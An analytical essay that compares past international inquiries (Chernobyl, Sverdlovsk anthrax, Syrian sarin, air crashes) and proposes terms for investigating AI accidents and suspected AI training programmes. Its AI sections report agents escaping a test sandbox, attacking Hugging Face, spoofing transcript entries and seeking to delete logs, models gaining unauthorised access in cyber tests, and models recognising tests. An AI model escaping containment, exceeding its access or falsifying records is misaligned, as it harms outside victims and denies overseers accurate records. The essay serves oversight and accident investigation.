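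## Four other inquiries into accidents and suspected weapons

SAGO could publish without China's consent, but that freedom did little to help it assess whether there had been an accident, because it never saw any laboratory's records. Investigators elsewhere have had different degrees of freedom and access. After Chernobyl, they depended on the host for nearly all their facts, as in Wuhan, but fuller information came out within a few years. In the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, they pieced together evidence that the secret police had failed to remove. In Syria, they took and sealed their own samples. After air crashes, foreign investigators have rights set by treaty, so they don't need to negotiate them.

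### Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a turbine test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear power, had no right to investigate. According to the IAEA, the Soviet Union offered information when the agency's head visited Moscow on 9 May, and the agency's board then called a meeting of experts. Soviet scientists presented their account in Vienna from 25 to 29 August.

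The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the agency, published its findings in September as the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The agency's catalogue describes it as an "agreed report" prepared jointly with the Soviet experts. The Soviet side attributed the accident to an unlikely series of rule violations by the operating staff. INSAG found this plausible and did not try to work out alternatives, as it acknowledged in its revised report, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7. It could not judge whether the rules suited the reactor, because it had no evidence on the point. It did warn in 1986 that it would be surprising if every detail turned out to be correct.

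The Soviet account in Vienna left out a fault in the control rods. Operators shut down a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into its core. At Chernobyl, most rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, and a fully raised rod had 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the channel. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the reaction there briefly sped up. In some conditions, an emergency shutdown could therefore cause a power surge. Soviet engineers had discovered the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes, but made none.

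Outsiders seem to have been the first to raise this fault in public. At the Vienna meeting, Soviet scientists had presented data on rod positions and power distribution just before the explosion. When some Western analysts put these data into their own models, they had difficulty reproducing the surge the Soviets had described, so they looked for another mechanism. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. The Vienna data were incomplete, but analysts could notice that something was missing because the data had to be consistent with the laws of physics.

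INSAG reconsidered its findings after two Soviet committees produced new reports, which it translated and printed as annexes to INSAG-7. The table shows some of the changes.

| INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
| Safety procedures forbade continuous running below 700 megawatts of heat | No such rule existed; INSAG had relied on spoken statements by Soviet experts |
| Staff broke the rules by blocking the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this, and had done so |
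| An automatic shutdown signal that staff had blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures required staff to block it at low power; the signal might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| An operator's error caused a steep fall in power before the test | Recent reports suggested no operator error as such |
| Staff had too few control rods in the core | Confirmed, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised |

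INSAG now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to weak regulation, though it still thought the staff had acted badly. They had changed the test on the spot and begun it at 200 megawatts, far below the planned level. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought even the revised report contained errors. In an article in Nuclear Engineering International, he disputed its account of the cooling water and said he had written to the head of the IAEA about the same mistake in 1987. Dyatlov had gone to prison for the accident, so he had a strong interest in the panel's conclusions, but he also knew the control room better than anyone on the panel.

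The revision took six years, and much of it depended on the host's own regulators. Until then, INSAG-1, a report from a respected international panel, put most of the blame on the reactor's operators, who had the least power to dispute it.

### Sverdlovsk

At least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but according to Medical Xpress (2016) it secretly continued and expanded its weapons programme for decades. The treaty did not set up an inspectorate, so nobody could demand entry to the site.

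Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, asked several times to bring independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1986 Soviet officials instead invited him to Moscow to talk to four doctors who had dealt with the outbreak. Two of the doctors came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, attributing 79 to eating infected meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) acknowledge that the four of them who attended found this explanation plausible, though they wanted more evidence. These scientists were well qualified to judge, but the explanation was wrong. The joint team in Wuhan also had to rely heavily on presentations by its hosts.

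The team finally worked in the city in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A local university invited its members, and an adviser to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, wrote letters of introduction. Five of the seven authors worked in the United States and two in Russia, including Olga Yampolskaya, who had treated victims in 1979. Local medical officials told the team that the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated the hospital and public health records. The team therefore assembled its own list of cases from several sources:

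- a list of 68 dead, with their addresses, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families
- interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families
- grave markers in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- hospital lists of about 110 patients screened for anthrax, and full case histories of five survivors

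These sources could be checked against each other. For example, 41 of the 42 people in the autopsy notes were on the compensation list, as were 46 of the 48 people recorded as dead on the hospital lists. A forger would have had to alter government files, doctors' private notes and gravestones in the same way.

The team then used a map to test the two explanations. Cases caused by bad meat should cluster around shops and kitchens, while cases caused by airborne spores should cluster where people were when the cloud passed. The team knew the home and workplace of 66 patients. It mapped them where they had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 57 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the others lived in the strip.

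Five patients who lived and normally worked elsewhere had attended military reserve classes at a base inside the strip. The classes began on Monday 2 April, a date one family confirmed from a diary. The first patients fell ill two days later. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown along the strip for most of that Monday and seldom came from that direction during the rest of April. Sheep and cattle had also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

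The team got the wind records from an archive in Colorado, where no Soviet official could have altered them. The autopsies supported the same conclusion. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) had already described Russian pathologists' evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores.

"This is definitive proof," Meselson said when the study came out, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. His claim is fair about where the spores came from, and later evidence has not overturned it. But the team interviewed no one in Compound 19 and could not say what its staff had been doing or why the spores escaped. Its estimates of the amount released ranged from a few milligrams to nearly a gram. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that workers had failed to replace an air filter, but he had heard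 this second-hand and dated the accident a few days earlier than the study did.

The same method would have worked less well in Wuhan. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so each case showed roughly where one person had breathed in spores. COVID-19 patients mostly caught the virus from each other, so a map of their homes soon shows the epidemic's spread rather than its origin.

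### Syria

The United Nations inquiry into chemical weapons in Syria began with a request from the Syrian government. On 20 March 2013, during the civil war, it asked for an investigation of an attack at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo, which it blamed on its opponents. France and the United Kingdom asked the UN to look at other incidents. A General Assembly resolution allowed the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, to open an inquiry without Syria's agreement. He wrote the terms of reference, but he had no power to send anyone into the country.

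The UN told Syria that it had to consider every credible allegation, and the two sides argued about access for months. An advance team waited in Cyprus from 7 April to 12 May, but the two sides agreed only in mid-August, according to the mission's final report, the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013). Holding out for a wider scope delayed the inquiry. The mission never reached Khan al-Asal because of the fighting, and it noted that samples taken there after six months would have been of very little value anyway.

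The inspectors were in Damascus when rockets hit the Ghouta suburbs on 21 August, killing hundreds of people. Ban told them to investigate that attack first. The opposition held the area, so the inspectors needed permission from both sides, and they worked during daily five-hour ceasefires. They spent two hours in one suburb and five and a half in two others, and a sniper fired on their convoy. They had only a little over twice as long on the ground as the joint team had at the WIV, but they collected physical evidence.

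The first report (United Nations, 2013) describes how the inspectors protected that evidence. Chemists prepared and sealed the sampling wipes in advance, on video. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until they reached the mission's office, where staff packed and sealed them. Inspectors handed them over in the Netherlands in exchange for receipts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) divided them between laboratories. The OPCW also mixed in clean samples and one to which it had added a known chemical. Both laboratories that tested the environmental samples found the added chemical, and neither found sarin, a nerve agent, in the clean ones.

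Two Syrian officials travelled with the samples, and reporters asked why nobody from the opposition had done so. The mission's head, the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, replied that the guidelines entitled the state concerned to a share of each sample, but that pieces of metal and soil are hard to divide, so the officials came along instead (United Nations, *Press Conference on Mission to Investigate Alleged Chemical Weapons Use in Syria*, 2013). This arrangement let Syria watch the evidence without controlling it.

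The mission found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets containing sarin had hit Ghouta. One laboratory found signs of sarin in 29 of 34 blood samples, and another found them in 31. Unlike the joint report on Wuhan, the published report includes a line list, with each patient's symptoms and results from both laboratories, so readers can correct errors in the text. For example, the text gives the positive rates for patients from Zamalka, one of the suburbs, as 91 and 85 per cent, but the line list shows that these are the rates for all the patients and that Zamalka's were 84 and 79 per cent.

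Readers can also see where the evidence was weaker. In Moadamiyah, the suburb visited first, neither laboratory found intact sarin in any of the 13 environmental samples. They found only related chemicals in a few, so the finding there depends mainly on the blood tests. The mission warned that people had walked over the sites and moved fragments before it arrived. It also chose the 36 survivors it examined from 80 put forward by local doctors in opposition territory. That could distort the picture of how many people fell ill and how badly, but sarin in the blood of dozens of people would be hard to fake.

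The mission refused to rely on other people's samples unless it could verify who had handled them. This ruled out positive results from Russia, France and the Syrian government, which were on different sides of the argument. The mission did use some blood that the Syrian government had kept from wounded soldiers, after taking fresh blood from the same men and confirming by DNA that the stored samples were theirs. A DNA match cannot show when blood was drawn, and the mission worded its findings on these cases more weakly than its findings on Ghouta.

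The mandate did not allow the mission to name the attacker. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief, described its task as finding out "whether, not who". But the mission published the directions from which two of the rockets had come, and others quickly drew conclusions about who was responsible. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the Report of the UN Investigation Mission* (2013) said there was "no room for doubt" that it was the Syrian government. Russia said it had evidence against the opposition, according to a reporter's question at a United Nations briefing.

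The narrow mandate probably helped the mission get in, since the Syrian government was one of the suspects. But it also made the best-placed investigators leave the most important question, who was responsible, to governments with a stake in the answer. A later UN-OPCW body had the power to name those responsible. SCM's *Both ISIL and Syrian Government responsible for use of chemical weapons* reports that this body blamed both the Syrian government and the Islamic State group for other attacks, but it did not cover Ghouta.

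The finding that someone used sarin in Ghouta has held up. Further laboratory results confirmed it by December 2013, and the Open Society Justice Initiative (2020) cited the mission's report in a criminal complaint over the attack. Syria's state news agency now blames the attack on the forces of the former government, which fell in 2024 (for example, Saloum (2026), *Treize ans après le massacre chimique de la Ghouta*). The agency now answers to that government's enemies, so its reversal adds little independent evidence.

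### Air accidents

Air crash investigations have followed standing rules for decades. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, the state where a crash happens leads the investigation, though it may hand all or part of it to another state. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home state, may each send an accredited representative with advisers, whom the host does not choose.

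Accredited representatives may visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, and take part when specialists read the flight recorders and when investigators discuss causes. They are entitled to full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible, and to copies of documents. In return, they may not publish information about the investigation without the host's consent. A state whose citizens died in the crash has fewer rights. It can send an expert to the site, but receives only the factual information that the host has approved for release.

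The host sends its draft report to the states taking part, which normally have 60 days to comment. It must then amend the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments. The joint team in Wuhan had no such rule.

Almost everyone involved in a crash investigation has something to lose. One state may want to protect its airline and another its aircraft industry. Annex 13 deals with this by letting rivals see the same evidence, which is often more realistic than looking for experts with no stake in the outcome.

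On 8 January 2020, minutes after Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 left Tehran, Iran's armed forces shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it. Under Annex 13, Iran's civil aviation authorities still led the investigation, although the country's military had caused the crash. Ukraine had the full rights of an accredited representative. Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens, was entitled only to more limited rights.

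Specialists in Paris did not read the flight recorders until July, six months after the crash, with foreign investigators present. Iran's final report, in March 2021, said the crew of a missile battery had failed to realign it after moving it, mistaken the airliner for an attacker and fired without permission. Ukraine rejected the report, and Canada's safety board complained that it did not explain why these errors had happened. That summer, a separate Canadian team concluded that the attack was not premeditated, but blamed recklessness and incompetence by Iranian officials.

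The treaty allowed foreign investigators to attend the reading of the flight recorders, which could show what had happened on board. Iran's military held the evidence about the decision to fire, and the treaty rights did little to help investigators obtain it. Annex 13 contains no penalty for a host that delays or withholds evidence, and the UN's aviation agency has no inspectors to send.

Even the right to comment on a draft does not guarantee that the final report will include the comments. Ethiopia led the investigation of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The American accident board agreed that the aircraft's flight-control software had repeatedly pushed its nose down, but thought the draft report paid too little attention to the pilots' actions. When Ethiopia published the final report in December 2022 without the board's latest comments,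 the board put them on its own website. The board had its own stake, since Boeing is American. But its investigators had seen the evidence, so their objections were specific, and readers could compare the two accounts.

### The five inquiries compared

| | Wuhan, 2021 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Sverdlovsk, 1992–93 | Syria, 2013 | Air accidents (Annex 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Right of entry** | None; WHO negotiated terms with China | None; the Soviet Union offered information | None; a local university invited the team after a change of government | None; the government and, in Ghouta, the opposition had to agree | Yes, for the states listed, but with no means of enforcing it |
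| **Choice of team** | WHO and China both had to agree; half the members were Chinese | An IAEA panel, working with Soviet experts | The scientists themselves | The UN, with experts from the OPCW and WHO | The host leads; other states name their own representatives |
| **Raw evidence** | Mostly summaries and spoken answers | Partial data from the plant | Interviews, graves, addresses and autopsy notes | The mission's own samples, interviews and measurements | Full access on paper; sometimes late or incomplete |
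| **Evidence from outside the host's control** | Published genomes | Foreign analysts' calculations, mostly after the report | Wind records and a satellite photograph | Tests in European laboratories | Design data from the manufacturer; recorders often read abroad |
| **Who signs the report** | The whole joint team | INSAG, in a text agreed with Soviet experts | The seven authors | The mission's three leaders | The host's investigators; other states may attach comments |

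These four cases cannot show which of these conditions matters most, because the inquiries differed in many other ways. The Soviet Union was opening up when its committees revised the Chernobyl story, and it no longer existed when Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk. Political change may have helped both inquiries more than their methods did. Some questions were also harder to answer than others. Sarin leaves traces in blood for weeks, and airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, but the first person infected with a new virus may never have seen a doctor. The origin of COVID-19 might therefore have remained unknown even if the study had been done on better terms.

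The choice of cases also favours inquiries that succeeded. People remember Sverdlovsk because the truth came out, and a successful cover-up would not appear in any such table. The cases are therefore better evidence of what is possible than of how often inquiries succeed. Scientists traced a leak 13 years after it happened without the official hospital records, and inspectors in the middle of a war used DNA to check blood samples that a suspect government had supplied. A host that calls such checks impractical for a laboratory in peacetime would need to explain why.

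## Terms for an inquiry into an AI accident or a suspected AI programme

The closest thing so far to an outside inquiry into an AI accident took place in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It then invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had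 used an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

OpenAI let the researchers in voluntarily, and American law did not require it to publish so much detail, as Platformer pointed out. Like the visitors to Wuhan, the researchers worked on terms that depended on the organisation they were examining.

### Which records matter, and who holds them

Most of the evidence that investigators wanted in Wuhan has a rough counterpart in an AI inquiry.

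| Wanted in Wuhan | Counterpart in an AI inquiry | Who holds it | How it can be lost or altered | What would authenticate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line list and patient records | Records of the model's actions, such as transcripts, commands and network traffic | The developer, cloud providers and victims | Automatic deletion after days or months; false entries made by the model | A match with the victims' own logs |
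| Stored blood and virus samples | Saved versions of the model | The developer and its cloud provider | Deletion in seconds; overwriting by later versions | A digital fingerprint taken earlier; the same responses to recorded inputs |
| Notebooks, freezer inventories and market sales books | Training records and chip-use logs | The developer and the data centre; chip sellers and power companies hold related records | Detailed logs may last only weeks, though invoices last years | Totals that fit the electricity used, the chips delivered and the models declared |
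| Staff blood tests and safety audits | Internal test results | The developer and any outside testers | Staff may repeat a test and keep only the best result | A full list of the tests run; a repeat by outsiders |
| Interviews with laboratory staff | Testimony from engineers, safety staff and contractors | The people themselves | Within days, memories fade and colleagues settle on one version | Private interviews, compared with dated messages |

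The victim's records are especially useful because the developer cannot edit them. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis. An investigator could compare those actions with OpenAI's transcripts, much as Meselson's team compared the pattern of deaths in Sverdlovsk with wind records kept in Colorado.

Ordinary repairs can destroy evidence before anyone knows there has been an accident. On 6 July OpenAI replaced an internal software server to close a security hole that agents had exploited. By OpenAI's account, the replacement erased every message that agents had left on an earlier board. The people who cleaned the Huanan market were likewise trying to stop an outbreak. Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before OpenAI's erasure and had to take the company's word that they were missing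 no critical steps.

Stored records can also reveal accidents that nobody noticed at the time. After OpenAI's disclosure, its competitor Anthropic searched old transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company could not have found this if it had deleted the transcripts after each test.

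Developers could make such records more trustworthy by sending hashes of them to an outside body every day. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the string completely. The hashes would not reveal what the records contain, but an investigator could use them to detect any later change. They would not show that the records were accurate or complete when the developer deposited the hashes.

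### Where the comparison breaks down

Digital records are easier to share than blood. The WIV had a limited amount of each staff sample, while a company can copy a transcript exactly in seconds and keep the original. The same ease of copying makes a saved model dangerous to hand over, because anyone who copies its weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model.

Investigators can also rerun a saved model, whereas nobody can rerun the first weeks of an epidemic. But a single rerun may show little. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The Hugging Face attack also grew out of contact between agents, after OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, so testing one agent alone would probably not reproduce it. A model may also behave differently when it can recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report*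 (2026) lists this among the limitations of its safety case, since models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Unlike a virus, an AI agent may be able to falsify the record of what it did. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained "spoofed" entries, in which an agent had run a different command from the one shown. The examples they found were small tests and easy to spot. Many agents had also looked for ways to edit or delete old logs, and the researchers could not rule out that some had succeeded.

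The researchers had more than a thousand very long transcripts and little time, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers caught late, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A later inquiry should at least repeat the main analyses with a model from another developer and have people check a random sample.

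The case for secrecy is stronger in an AI inquiry than it was in Wuhan. Hospitals can anonymise patient data, but the details that explain a model's behaviour may also help a competitor build a better one. Attackers also target investigators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but the attempts are a good reason for investigators to leave a model's weights on the developer's premises.

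The host of an AI inquiry may be a company, a government or both. A company answers to courts and customers. Its government can order it to open its files or forbid it to show them to foreigners, so an inquiry team may need permission from both the company and the government. A company can also keep its staff in one country, its chips in another and its logs with a cloud provider in a third.

### The rules as of December 2026

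Several laws now oblige AI developers to report accidents or accept audits. They apply mainly to the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Status | Main duty | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No inspection by foreign or international teams |
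| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | No inspection by foreign or international teams |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits from 2028 | An auditor, but no foreign or international teams |
| EU AI Act | Rules for the most capable general-purpose models apply, with enforcement since August 2026 | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and can appoint independent experts |

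None of these laws gives another government or an international body the right to enter a developer's premises. The EU comes closest, because its AI Office can fine an American company that refuses it access to a model sold in Europe. But the Act excludes military systems and, for the most part, models still in research. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so even the EU's powers might not have covered it.

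LawAI, a legal research institute, says the case for compulsory reporting is that it closes a gap between what companies know and what governments know. California's definition of a reportable incident leaves part of that gap open. It covers certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on whether the agents' deception met the last test, which lawyers could argue either way. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so a foreign victim could not use that law to obtain one.

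The Illinois audits could help an inquiry by giving investigators a description of a company's safeguards dated before the accident, much as the WIV's blood samples from April 2019 could have provided a baseline. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reported that California's legislature has also advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations.

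The main diplomatic proposal comes from the United Kingdom, which takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The UK's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

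The British government wants this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The G20 is a sensible place to try, since the United States and China are both members. But the announcement doesn't propose a right of entry or specify who would choose the independent experts. If governments agree only on the principle, an inquiry would have to start with the same negotiation that WHO faced in 2020.

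Researchers have worked out some of the missing details. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose that developers keep activity logs, documentation and information about an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. For disputes between states, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. They warn that much of the technology does not exist yet or needs testing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and track chips to enforce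 the limits.

In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst incidents, or at least review it in depth, according to The Decoder. They would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

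### What METR was allowed to see

METR got much less than that at OpenAI. Its researchers spent six days on site over three visits. OpenAI limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of its infrastructure, and its plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the company's 37-page account, released the same day, covered events before and after the attack. The outside researchers had not seen that account before its release and had no mandate to check its claims.

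But Wijk and colleagues' access improved as they asked questions. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited the team back after they questioned in one draft how it had assembled the data, and again after they noted in another that the data were incomplete. They could then compare about 1,300 transcripts with the dump of the message board, and they concluded that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The joint team in Wuhan had no comparable way to count what was missing.

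OpenAI could redact non-public information, but it had agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also disclosed that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their findings, and the disclosure at least makes readers aware of the pressure. WHO had faced a similar choice between access and influence.

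A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted companies to give neutral investigators the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American transport accident board, and suggested requiring this by law if they refused. The criticism of the scope is fair, but when a report lists its exclusions, the next investigator can start with them.

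METR's work at Anthropic shows what reviewers can achieve with different degrees of access. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers had not intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic had raised its own estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low".

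The October reviewers based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, which was fuller than the published one. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also reported that some examples in the internal version, which the public could not examine, made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

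Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that its comments led only to small changes that did not affect their conclusions. The veto is still a bad term, because the public may never hear of a critical review that a company blocks, and the reviews that do appear could make the company look better than it is.

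Four days before that review appeared, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving METR much wider access to its internal systems. The first results came out on 5 November. Under the new terms, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

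So METR saw more in November, but readers had to take more on trust. The wider access still made a difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A modest review can catch errors too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion about risk but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. It published its original review alongside an updated one, which is good practice for an accident inquiry because readers can see what changed after the host responded. METR's March review (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers knew what they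 could look up themselves.

### A serious accident whose host cooperates

Suppose a company's agents escape from a test and disrupt the electricity grid of a neighbouring country, and hospital patients die in the blackout. The company admits that its agents were responsible. Its government and the neighbour's both want an inquiry. These terms would suit them:

1. Scope: the team will establish what the agents did, how they escaped, why they behaved as they did and why nobody stopped them sooner. It may follow the evidence to earlier training, other models and later events.
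2. Preservation: within 24 hours of discovering the accident, the company will stop automatic deletion, save every version of the models involved and send hashes of its records to the inquiry. It will copy affected systems before repairing them, unless the delay would endanger people.
3. Team: a standing international body will choose the members from experts it has already vetted, and will publish their interests. The company may object to a conflict of interest in writing. The company and both governments may each send a representative, who will see the evidence but not write the findings.
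4. Raw data: the team may read complete transcripts, choose its own samples, search the training data and run the models on the company's premises.
5. Interviews: the team will choose its witnesses and question them without managers or company lawyers present. Witnesses may bring their own lawyers, and the company will not punish anyone for answering.
6. Dissent: any member may add a separate opinion. The company and both governments will have 60 days to comment on the draft, and the team will print any comments it does not accept.
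7. Refusals: the report will list every request that anyone refused, limited or answered late, with the reason given and the effect on the findings.

The second clause would be the first to become hard to follow. Engineers will want to wipe compromised machines during the outage, and they may be right to. The company should then record what it erased, when, and on whose order. The team would then have more information than OpenAI could provide about the board it wiped on 6 July.

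Next the team would compare the company's transcripts with the grid operator's logs. If 300 transcripts picked at random all match, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the set are wrong. This would not rule out a few carefully falsified transcripts, so the team should also read every transcript from the minutes before the blackout. The company can suggest transcripts, but it should not draw the random sample.

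With good logs on both sides, the team could probably establish which commands caused the blackout. It would find it harder to explain why the agents sent them. It could run the saved model in a copy of the test and search for training tasks that had rewarded similar behaviour, which Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to do at OpenAI. If the results were mixed, the clause on dissent would let members publish their different readings instead of merging them into a phrase like "extremely unlikely".

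The representatives resemble those that states send to air crash investigations under Annex 13, and they would bring a similar problem, since the neighbour's experts might learn commercial secrets useful to their own country's AI companies. The team could let them examine only evidence about the accident, and only on the premises. It should not exclude them, because the neighbour holds the grid logs and has the strongest reason to look for mistakes in the company's account.

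### A suspected programme whose host denies it

The harder case is a suspected programme. Suppose several states have agreed not to train any model above a certain size without an outside safety test, but have not agreed on inspections. Satellite pictures and chip sales suggest that one of them has an unregistered data centre with about 10,000 advanced chips. Its government says the centre has trained only one model, which is below the limit, and calls the accusation espionage.

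No company has asked for help here, and the host's main fear may be that inspectors will copy its technology. The draft terms therefore set out what the host could withhold from them.

| Subject | Draft term | What the host keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The team will find out what the chips computed between two dates. It may follow transfers of chips or data to other sites. | Work unrelated to AI training, once the team has confirmed what it is |
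| Preservation | From the day of the request, the host will keep chip logs and saved models, deposit their hashes and let the team seal a sample of machines. | The unsealed machines, which can go on working |
| Team | An international body will propose 20 vetted people. The host may strike out three without giving reasons, and the body will choose from the rest. | A limited veto |
| Raw data | The team will count chips, measure electricity with its own instruments and rerun parts of the declared training in a secure room. | The model's weights and code, which stay in the room |
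| Interviews | The team will pick names from staff and shift lists and speak to people alone, outside the country if they wish. | Answers to questions outside the agreed scope |
| Dissent | The team will publish its report without the host's consent and include any separate opinions. | A printed reply of its own |
| Refusals | The international body will publish each refusal within seven days, even if the visit never starts. | The right to state its reasons |

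The raw data would let the team check the host's story with some arithmetic. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity, and that the centre has run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is then

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of training a simple language model at six operations for each of its parameters (the individual numbers among its weights) and each piece of text it reads. If the declared model has 200 billion parameters and read 15 trillion pieces of text, it needed

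6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion = 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

About 1.3 × 10^25 operations are missing, or roughly 38 days of work for the whole centre. This doesn't prove there was a secret model, because the engineers may have abandoned some runs or used the chips for customers, and the gap disappears if training used only about 23 per cent of the chips' capacity. But the team can now ask for the records of particular days.

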